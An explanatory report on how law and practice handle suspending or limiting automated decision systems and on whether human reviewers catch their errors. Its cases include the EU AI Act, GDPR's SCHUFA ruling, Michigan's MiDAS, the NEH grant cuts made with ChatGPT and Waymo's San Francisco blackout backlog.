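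"Risk" here has a narrower meaning than usual: possible harm to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose, as set out in Article 79. An office can make any partial cuts it likes below that level of risk, but Article 26 mentions only suspension once the level is reached. An office that has stopped using the software for large families but kept it for everyone else could argue that the remaining use presents no such risk. That seems sensible, but it could be disputed because the wording refers to suspending "that system".

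An operator that has "reason" to suspend a system must also report, which may discourage it from concluding that it has such reason. Fines for breaking the deployer rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined. Public bodies such as benefits offices may therefore have the strongest incentive to delay suspension.

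Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Article 79 lets a national authority investigate. If the authority finds a breach, it orders the operator to take corrective action within at most 15 working days. If the operator does too little, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system on the national market, withdraw it or recall it. Of the Act's provisions, this power to restrict most clearly allows an intermediate step, but it applies only after an investigation and a missed deadline.

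Most of these requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, including Articles 14, 20 and 26. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. National Law Review notes that the original date for the first group was 2 August 2026.

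Article 79 is in a different chapter, so it has applied since 2 August 2026 under the general rule in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. An authority can therefore already act against a system that breaks a rule now in force, such as the ban on social scoring. But it can't yet fault benefits software for failing high-risk requirements that don't apply until December 2027.

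Older systems may be exempt for longer. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply regardless. A lender that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years. If it then discovers a serious fault, it has a reason to patch the system rather than redesign it, because a thorough redesign might bring the system under the Act.

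### When a score counts as the decision

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Rödl & Partner's *France* (2025) describes this as a prohibition by default, with exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions that a law authorises. Where an organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

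Much then depends on the word "solely". In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a bank had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it would describe its method only in general terms. It argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

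The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a score it hadn't calculated, and the credit agency, which could, would have had no duty under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The ruling comes close to turning Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority into law. The bank had formal authority, but the score had much of the real authority. By the same reasoning, moving the heating-allowance office's claims from step 1 to step 3 may not take them outside Article 22. If the clerk signs most of the software's answers unread, a court could well find that the software still decides. This is an inference, though a fairly natural one, because the case concerned two separate companies rather than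 a clerk and software in one office.

The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an international forum of privacy regulators, similarly noted in a resolution on human oversight that some data protection laws treat a decision as fully automated unless human oversight is sufficient and genuine. Reviewing a sample of claims, however thoroughly, would not meet that test for the claims nobody read.

The GDPR allows intermediate steps. Under Article 58, a data protection authority can order an organisation to change how it processes data, limit the processing temporarily or permanently, or ban it. For example, an authority could bar a lender from refusing applicants on their credit score alone but let it keep using the score as one factor among several.

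### Canada ties human involvement to impact

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts federal systems into four levels by the impact of their decisions. Software may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The directive is an internal government policy rather than a statute, so departments answer mainly to the Treasury Board.

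The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers systems that only assist an officer, even if the officer makes the final decision. This makes the directive harder to avoid by having an officer sign off on the system's output.

A department works out a system's level with a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. As updated in May 2026, it has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. A score above 50% of that maximum puts the system at level III, and a score above 75% puts it at level IV. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards such as consultation and data quality. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points may deduct 15% from its risk score.

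Suppose a system scores 90 risk points, or 53%. This puts it on level III, where an officer must decide every case. If the department also collects 62 safeguard points, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system moves to level II, where it may decide alone. Some of those safeguards probably do make the system safer, but it is odd to let consultation and good records replace an officer who reads the file. Under the tool's instructions, departments that don't know an answer must also choose the option with the lowest score, so not knowing the answer to a risk question can lower the system's level.

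The level depends on what is at stake, not on how well the system is working. If a level II system's error rate triples, it stays on level II until a new assessment changes the score. The directive requires a review on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. A rising error rate does not trigger a review, so other provisions have to deal with it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and staff overrides, and use them to take corrective action. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists better testing and monitoring among the changes.

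The directive has also been unusual in addressing fallbacks. Its 2023 text required recovery strategies and continuity plans for higher-impact systems in case the software became unavailable. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed removing this requirement as redundant, because the government's general security policy already covers continuity. A department would need a plan under either text. But a plan for a server failure may assume that the same software will return to service, which doesn't help if the department no longer trusts it.

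### The US rule on stopping federal AI

Federal agencies in the United States follow M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum but kept much of its approach. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace both memoranda to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academia.

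The memorandum sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. These practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained operators, and timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document them. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI functionality.

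The duty to stop applies to the AI functionality rather than to the whole information system around it, so an agency could stop an AI tool from recommending refusals and keep the database, the forms and the payment software. The monitoring rule also calls for "appropriate mitigations" when problems appear, which leaves room for a lower limit on stakes or more human review before a full stop.

An agency might also reduce the AI's role until its output is no longer a principal basis for the decision, and the minimum practices would then not apply. Adding human oversight is not enough in itself, because a use can be high-impact with or without it. As in SCHUFA, the result depends on how much weight the output carries.

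An agency can keep a non-compliant system running in several ways. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them. The officer is also responsible for promoting AI across the agency, and so has a stake in the success of the systems under review. An independent reviewer must examine the impact assessment, but the reviewer also works for the agency.

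The memorandum's definition of AI also leaves out systems that follow only rules written by people. The rules-based software that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to rate disabilities therefore seems to fall outside that definition, even though a wrong rule can deny benefits as reliably as a badly trained model can.

Outsiders have little power to force a reduction because the memorandum creates no rights for the public. A veteran, for example, can't sue an agency merely for breaking it. When OMB prepared the earlier version, one commenter doubted that it could legally make agencies stop using non-compliant AI. OMB (2024) replied that statutes including the AI in Government Act gave it that power.

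### Rules for refusals

Some US rules never let an automated system make certain decisions, which avoids the question of when to stop it. In 2015 the Labor Department told states how to protect unemployment insurance claimants suspected of being overpaid (Unemployment Insurance Program Letter 01-16). A computer match between benefit and wage records can start an inquiry, but the state must verify the information and give the claimant a chance to respond before deciding against her. The match may be wrong because, for example, an employer reported wages in the wrong week.

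Health insurance laws limit AI's authority to refuse care. California's SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, forbids AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, which only a physician or another qualified health professional may determine. Modifying care includes approving only part of a request, such as ten days in hospital when the doctor asked for twenty.

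Arizona's HB 2175 took effect in July 2026. It requires an insurer's medical director to review each case individually before the insurer refuses a claim or an advance request for care as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Both laws still let an insurer use software to approve claims, so in effect they limit the software to approvals, even if its error rate improves.

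A permanent rule like this needs no trigger, so the insurer can't delay applying it until someone proves a fault. But the rule also doesn't become stricter when problems get worse. If the software starts steering clinicians toward wrong refusals, neither law requires a further reduction, such as a move to step 4.

### Plans for the day after

The rules differ in how much they require an operator to prepare before anything goes wrong.

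| Rule | Partial cuts | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk rules from December 2027) | Authorities may restrict, but deployers facing a serious risk must suspend | Trained overseers and a safe way to stop |
| GDPR | Authorities may limit or ban processing | For consent and contract cases, someone who can review a decision |
| Canada's directive | Human involvement rises with impact level | A continuity plan for higher-impact systems, there or under security policy |
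| M-25-21 | Agencies may stop the AI function and keep the rest | A plan to discontinue, and a fail-safe "when practicable" |
| Labor Department letter | A match may start an inquiry but not settle it | Staff to verify matches |
| California and Arizona insurance laws | Software may approve but not refuse for medical necessity | Clinicians to decide refusals |

The insurance laws come closest to guaranteeing a working fallback, because insurers need clinicians every day to refuse coverage. The other rules mostly require a way to stop the system or review its decisions, and include much less about who will do its work afterwards. For example, an agency could meet the memorandum's requirement for a plan to discontinue a system by explaining only how to switch the software off.

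The housing office could write such a page in an afternoon, but its applicants would still wait 48 weeks. A more useful rule would require the office to state how many claims its clerks can decide in a week without the software, and to prove it once a year by having them decide that many. This would cost money even in years when nothing fails, but a manager who knows the clerks can cope would have one less reason to leave a faulty system running.

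## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency started using software to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. Most findings took effect without any staff member looking at them. A later human review rejected 85% of the findings the software had made alone and 44% of those staff had helped to make. That 44% amounted to nearly 10,000 unsound accusations that staff had failed to catch.

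### Michigan's fraud findings

Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the state's unemployment agency spent about $44 million replacing a 30-year-old mainframe with MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. The agency wanted to pay only people entitled to benefits, handle claims faster, and save money by cutting more than 400 workers, about a third of its staff. The old system had required a person to review fraud accusations, but MiDAS could accuse people and decide their cases without one.

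The number of people suspected of fraud soon grew fivefold. The penalty was 400% of the sum in question, the highest in the country, and the state could take it out of people's wages and tax refunds. MiDAS accused some people who had never received benefits. Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that some of the accused went bankrupt or lost their homes.

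The agency's funds grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in just over a year. It defended MiDAS against internal warnings, even though administrative judges were reviewing or overturning 64% of its fraud findings. Charette says the agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in September 2015, after pressure from the federal government and a lawsuit filed that month. The agency says it stopped in August, which would be before the lawsuit.

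The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled that suit in early 2017. The terms, set out in its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), confirmed changes the agency had already made: trained staff review every potential fraud case, and the agency doesn't collect money while an appeal is pending. On the five-step scale, fraud cases had moved from step 1 to roughly step 3.

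A separate class action, *Bauserman*, ended in a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. Carr says the court approved it in January 2024. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Claimants in Bauserman case against UIA must return signed release* (2024) gives the date as January 2023, which is probably a mistake because the news reports Carr cites appeared in January 2024.

### What the error rates measure

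Staff rechecked the old findings in several batches.

| Findings rechecked | Number | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Cases withdrawn from administrative judges, 2015 | 7,328 | 92% |
| Computer alone, first batch, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer and staff, interim count, May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Computer alone, final count, August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer and staff, final count, August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

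The first row comes from FOX 17 (2015), which reported that staff had confirmed fraud in only 582 cases. The second row is the source of the 93% error rate that many accounts, including Carr's, give for MiDAS as a whole. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), staff had rejected 20,965 of the 22,427 findings they had reviewed, out of 53,633 that the system had flagged. If those 22,427 findings are part of the final count of 40,195, staff rejected about 74% of the rest.

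The final figures come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which adds that in most of the rejected findings, the person had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to defraud anyone. MiDAS had often identified a real overpayment but wrongly attributed it to fraud, which was still a serious mistake with a 400% penalty at stake.

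Staff involvement probably reduced errors, since it included contact with claimants, but the final figures aren't enough to tell by how much. The error rate was half as high in cases that involved staff, though nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random. The computer started all of them and referred some to an investigator, and the referred cases may have had stronger evidence of fraud from the start. The figures also leave out 4,955 cases that went through appeals, and the people who appealed may have differed between the groups.

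Reviewers are unlikely to catch errors that come from averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that staff rejected 6,872 of the 14,454 findings in the interim count, 72% of them because the agency had averaged wages this way. Suppose a woman earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging makes it look as if she earned about $460 in each of the 13 weeks and hid her wages while claiming benefits.

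This was the agency's own practice, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed. An investigator who followed it would have reached the same wrong result however carefully she read the file. Without these cases, staff would have rejected only about 13% of the findings in the interim count. The agency dropped the accusation unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and many employers didn't, so some of these people may have worked while claiming benefits.

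In another 15% of the rejected findings, staff had reached the claimant and learned something new, which a reviewer can't do by only rereading the information the computer used.

### When a person and an AI do better together

Experiments can provide the controlled comparison that Michigan's figures don't. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together.

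The table expresses the differences in units of standard deviation so that tasks scored differently can be compared. A negative number means the combination did worse.

| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
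| The same, for decisions among fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating text, images and the like | +0.19 (not significant) |

People usually did better with an AI's help, but when the AI was more accurate than they were, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. In one experiment, for example, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

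In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. This is step 3, the arrangement an organisation is most likely to choose when it wants a person back in charge.

Simple arithmetic shows why a reviewer can make good software worse. Let *e* be the share of the software's answers that are wrong, *d* the share of those wrong answers that the clerk corrects, and *f* the share of right answers that she changes to wrong ones. If each claim has only two possible answers, the error rate after her review is

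*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Review reduces errors only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the software's error rate, *d* is the probability that the reviewer corrects a wrong answer, and *f* is the probability that the reviewer changes a right answer to a wrong one. If the software is wrong 2% of the time, it gives 49 right answers for every wrong one, so the reviewer has to be more than 49 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one.

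In the heating-allowance example, the software does badly on large families' claims. Suppose a clerk at step 3 corrects half of its wrong answers but also changes 3% of its right answers to wrong ones.

| | Software alone | Clerk reviews the software's answer | Clerk alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large families (400 claims) | 20% wrong | 12.4% wrong | 5% wrong |
| Everyone else (9,600 claims) | 2% wrong | 3.9% wrong | 5% wrong |

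Review reduces errors for large families, though less than leaving the software out altogether, and nearly doubles the error rate for everyone else. If the office sent all 10,000 claims to step 3, it would make about 430 errors a year, compared with 272 if it left the software alone. The values of *d* and *f* are invented, but an office can measure its own. An office that reduces its software's authority because the software is doing badly has good reason to expect reviewers to help. If the software is accurate but has lost its authority because of legal problems or a lack of public acceptance, adding a reviewer may well reduce accuracy. That loss may be justified, but the office should expect it.

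### Evidence from newer systems

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis were simpler than today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the work for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI performed 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the results, because few of the experiments tested the AI by itself.

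The pipeline was checked by hand on only 30 papers at each stage, so some details may be wrong. But the broad pattern closely matches the earlier analysis, and the problem has clearly persisted as models have improved.

The two analyses reached different results on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, results were no better in experiments where the AI explained its answer or stated its confidence than in the others. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone. The comparison is exploratory, and experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways.

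An AI's stated confidence may help reviewers only if it is informative. In an experiment described in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), people first answered alone and then with advice from one of several AIs. All the AIs were right 66% of the time, but they differed in how reliably their confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones, measured on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. An increase of 0.1 on that scale went with a gain of about two percentage points over the better of the person and the AI. An office that has just discovered a fault should be careful about relying on stated confidence, since a system that misreads large families' claims may report just as much confidence for them as for other claims.

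*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a person and an AI each give a yes-or-no answer with a level of confidence. If the correlation between their errors is above a threshold, no way of combining their answers can beat the better of the two. In Michigan's wage averaging, the errors were close to fully correlated, because the computer and the investigators were wrong about the same people for the same reason.

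### Automation bias and Green's case against relying on reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a clerk overlooks a missing payslip that the software didn't flag. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's advice even though the information on file contradicts it.

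*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites evidence that experts are also susceptible to automation bias, and that the bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Charette mentions software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs that set disability benefits well above what human raters would have approved. Staff overrode only 2% of its 1.4 million ratings.

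Reviewers also override the system when they should not. In several parts of the United States, judges often override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Telling reviewers to disagree more often would therefore not solve the problem.

Green examined 41 policy documents that called for some form of human oversight, from bans on fully automated decisions to requirements that oversight be "meaningful". He argues that they share two flaws. First, people can't provide the oversight the policies require. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. Second, the policies make it easier to adopt bad algorithms, because the promise of oversight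 reassures the public and shifts blame to front-line staff. After Detroit's wrongful arrests, for instance, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work rather than facial recognition.

Green's reasoning about the first flaw applies best where the algorithm is better than the staff. The 2024 meta-analysis supports him there, but it also found that where people were better, people and algorithm together did better than either alone. When an organisation takes cases away from a system because the system handles them badly, its staff are often better at those cases. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of its errors.

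He also judges oversight mainly by whether people improve on the algorithm's answers when they have much the same information. The staff in Michigan instead sought new information by telephoning claimants, which led them to drop about 1,000 accusations in the interim count alone.

The second flaw is harder to address. Better reviewers would not make an unjust use of an algorithm just, and could make that use harder to oppose. In the experiments on courts, even a brief human review made an algorithm seem fair, which supports this worry.

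Green wants an agency to show that people can oversee an algorithm before adopting it, not to drop human oversight and let the algorithm run alone. The agency would run experiments with laypeople and then with its own staff, publish the results, and seek approval from the public or an elected body. An office that has to restrict its software within days has no time for this. But it could test its clerks at steps 3 and 4 while the software is working well, so that it already knows which arrangement to use when it has to restrict the software.

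### The chairman who signed nothing

In early April 2025, more than 1,400 scholars, museums and other recipients received letters saying that the US National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) was ending their grants. The letters carried the name of the NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon (2026) found that McDonald had formal authority over the grants but almost no real authority. Two employees of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had chosen the grants, and DOGE staff had written the letters and typed his signature.

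One of the two, Justin Fox, had pasted short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He didn't define DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). He asked for a yes or no and a reason in under 120 characters. ChatGPT returned a yes for a whaling museum that wanted to offer visitors an inclusive experience, and for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany. The government couldn't give one example of Fox reviewing one of ChatGPT's reasons, disagreeing with it and sparing the grant.

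Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, writes that DOGE made ChatGPT's answers the basis for ending all of the more than 1,400 grants. McMahon counts only 1,057 grants that ended because of a supposed link to DEI, and the lists behind them combined ChatGPT's answers with ratings by the agency's own staff.

McDonald didn't know that anyone had used ChatGPT, but he noticed that some of the reasons showed no link to DEI. He emailed DOGE asking it to spare those grants, while conceding that "it's your decision". DOGE refused. McMahon called his name on the letters "a fig leaf".

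McMahon ruled in May 2026 that DOGE had no legal power to end the grants, and that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. According to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026), she permanently blocked the government from enforcing them. The government had argued that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's chosen instrument. Her main grounds would also have applied if Fox had sorted the grants by hand, so the ruling doesn't set a standard for how carefully officials must review AI output.

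Automation bias doesn't explain all of this. Reviewers also have little reason to check an answer they want to hear. Fox was looking for grants to end, and he defended some of ChatGPT's oddest answers under oath.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024. The overseer needs to understand the system well enough, have the self-control to act on her own judgment, have the power to intervene, and want what the oversight is meant to achieve. McDonald could see that some answers were wrong and wanted to act, but he lacked the power. Fox had the power, but he didn't know what ChatGPT took DEI to mean and wasn't trying to protect sound grants from wrongful termination.

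### Designs for hybrid review

The best-supported change is to have the reviewer make a preliminary decision before seeing the AI's answer, as at step 4. Green cites two experimental studies suggesting that this can improve results, though he treats the idea as promising but in need of more testing.

The possible gain is large. For the 400 large families, suppose the clerk's 5% of mistakes and the software's 20% are independent. Both will be wrong on 1% of claims, and nobody will notice those errors. They will disagree on 23%, or 92 claims, which go to a second clerk. If she also gets 5% wrong, the final error rate is about 2%, compared with 5% for one clerk alone and 12.4% at step 3.

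These figures are optimistic because disputed claims are probably harder than average, and the mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. If both clerks follow a mistaken rule that is also in the software, as in Michigan, step 4 won't catch the error. The office also has to keep the software's answer hidden from the clerks, which is difficult if they see only refusals.

Requiring written reasons is common, but the evidence for it is weaker. Some agencies require staff to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Green lists this among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. It could easily backfire, because a clerk who must write a paragraph to disagree but only click to agree will be tempted to click. An office should ask for a sentence or two in both cases, including something from the file that the software didn't supply. The NEH spreadsheets had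 a reason for each grant flagged as DEI, but ChatGPT wrote many of those reasons.

Reasons may be more useful to whoever checks the decision later. McDonald and the judge could both see from ChatGPT's one-line reasons that something had gone wrong.

Planted test cases measure what share of the system's errors reviewers catch. The office adds claims with deliberately wrong answers to the clerk's normal work and removes them before any letter goes out. If she catches 30 of 60 planted errors, her true detection rate is probably between 37% and 63%. If she also corrected 40 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 80 in total, and she missed about 40. The office couldn't estimate the number of missed errors from her override rate alone.

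The case for planting errors rests more on this arithmetic than on experiments in offices. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors resemble real ones and the answers are graded correctly. If Michigan had planted cases in 2014 and graded the answers by its own wage-averaging rule, investigators who repeated the agency's mistake would have received full marks. The office should also plant some claims with correct but surprising answers, or clerks will learn to reject anything that looks odd.

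None of this helps a reviewer who has no time to read the file or no power to change the result. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three arrangements, using the example of a driver with a route planner. In the first, the driver can only accept or reject a single route. In the second, the driver chooses from several routes at the end. In the third, the driver works with the planner throughout, on everything from the destination to the number of stops. They argue that someone who can only accept or reject is especially prone to fatigue, automation bias and a lack of courage. The third arrangement gives a person the most influence, but it also makes it harder to say afterwards who was responsible for the result.

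The argument is formal and draws on earlier research rather than a new experiment. The NEH case supports its point about power, since McDonald found errors and could do nothing about them. But the American judges who override risk scores have that power and often use it badly. An office therefore needs both to give clerks the authority to refuse and to check how they use it. How much time clerks get depends largely on how many of them there are. Ascher would also have agencies use language models only where officials can meaningfully check the work.

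Another design gives people and the AI different parts of a task. Combinations that divided the work this way did better in the 2026 meta-analysis, but that is a correlation, and the 2024 analysis had only three such experiments, with a positive but non-significant result. Still, the design suits fraud cases well. Software can compare millions of wage records and flag the mismatches, while an investigator calls the claimant and finds out whether she meant to deceive anyone. MiDAS did both jobs in 40,195 cases, and most of the findings that staff later rejected were wrong about intent.

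## What if there are too few reviewers?

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote human assistant to confirm that they can go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and waiting cars blocked streets until the company paused its service.

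Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller. It describes the assistants' answers as advice that a car may reject, but a car that won't move until it gets an answer depends on someone being free to give one.

### How the backlog formed

Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they had little trouble for the first few hours. Requests rose far above usual at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. The cars logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals.

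Suspending the service did not clear the streets. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Incidents peaked from 6 to 8 pm, after the suspension. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of two hours and 36 minutes on hold. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo later told city supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers to the hotline.

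Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Whether that is too few depends on how often the vehicles request help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose this.

A short surge can cause a long delay. Suppose assistants can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive 6. If 20 a minute arrive for half an hour, 300 requests are waiting at the end. Once arrivals return to normal, the assistants can clear only 4 of these a minute, so they need another 75 minutes to catch up. If they normally received 9 requests a minute, they would need five hours.

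Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars had problems. Smith speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the order in which assistants answer requests may also have mattered, because if one robotaxi is blocking another, answering the second car's question first achieves nothing. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that the cars also lost their mobile connection. Waymo did not mention this in its filing, but if it happened, more assistants would not have helped those cars.

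Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests, and can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. The second change gives the cars more authority because people could not keep up. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can handle that authority, though a person may have confirmed some of them. But the change helps only in blackouts. Robotaxis stalled again in the crowds on 4 July 2026, and *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports another pause in November because of flooded streets.

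### A shortage that lasts

The blackout was over in days, but a government agency may be short of staff for years. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that his agency no longer had the resources to keep a human in the loop. He was referring to AI agents for IT and security work, not benefit decisions. He would let agents run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency monitored its networks continuously.

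Narrow permissions are a sensible way to reduce an agent's authority without using up reviewers' time. They are less helpful for benefit claims, because software that can only grant or refuse a claim can still do so wrongly. An agency that can't review every claim can still review some, and its choice of which claims to review matters a great deal.

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims a day and its 100 reviewers can each read 30. If it sends every claim to a reviewer, the backlog grows by 7,000 a day. After 20 working days, 140,000 claims are waiting, and a new applicant can expect to wait 47 working days.

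The agency sorts the claims by how much a mistake would cost. Reviewers catch 60% of the software's errors and, for now, never change a right answer to a wrong one.

| Stakes | Claims a day | Share wrong | Loss per error | Expected daily loss | Loss avoided per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 8% | €5,000 | €400,000 | €240 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 4% | €1,000 | €120,000 | €24 |
| Low | 6,000 | 2% | €100 | €12,000 | €1.20 |

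Without review, the agency can expect mistakes to cost €532,000 a day. The next table compares ways of using the reviewers.

| Claims reviewed | Number | Errors caught | Daily saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 3,000 | 60% | €95,760 |
| All high-stakes and 2,000 medium | 3,000 | 60% | €288,000 |
| All high-stakes, all medium and 2,000 low, at double the pace | 6,000 | 30% | €157,200 |
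| Every claim, with 334 reviewers | 10,000 | 60% | €319,200 |

By choosing claims according to their stakes, 100 reviewers achieve about 90% of what 334 could achieve by reading everything. Random selection achieves 30%.

Asking reviewers to work faster can reduce the saving, though a manager under pressure may prefer it because it raises the share of claims that a person has seen. If reviewers catch half as many errors at double the pace, the saving falls by €130,800 a day. The faster pace increases the saving only if the catch rate stays above about 55%, because the extra 3,000 claims carry little expected loss.

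The same figures can help decide how many reviewers to hire. The next 34 reviewers would cover the remaining medium-stakes claims and save roughly €720 a day each. After that, a new reviewer would read only low-stakes claims and save €36 a day, which is less than her wages.

### The general rule

The agency should rank claims by the expected loss that a minute of review avoids. As before, *e* is the software's error rate and *d* the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects. If *L* is the loss from a wrong decision and *m* the minutes a review takes, the value of a minute is

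*edL*/*m*.

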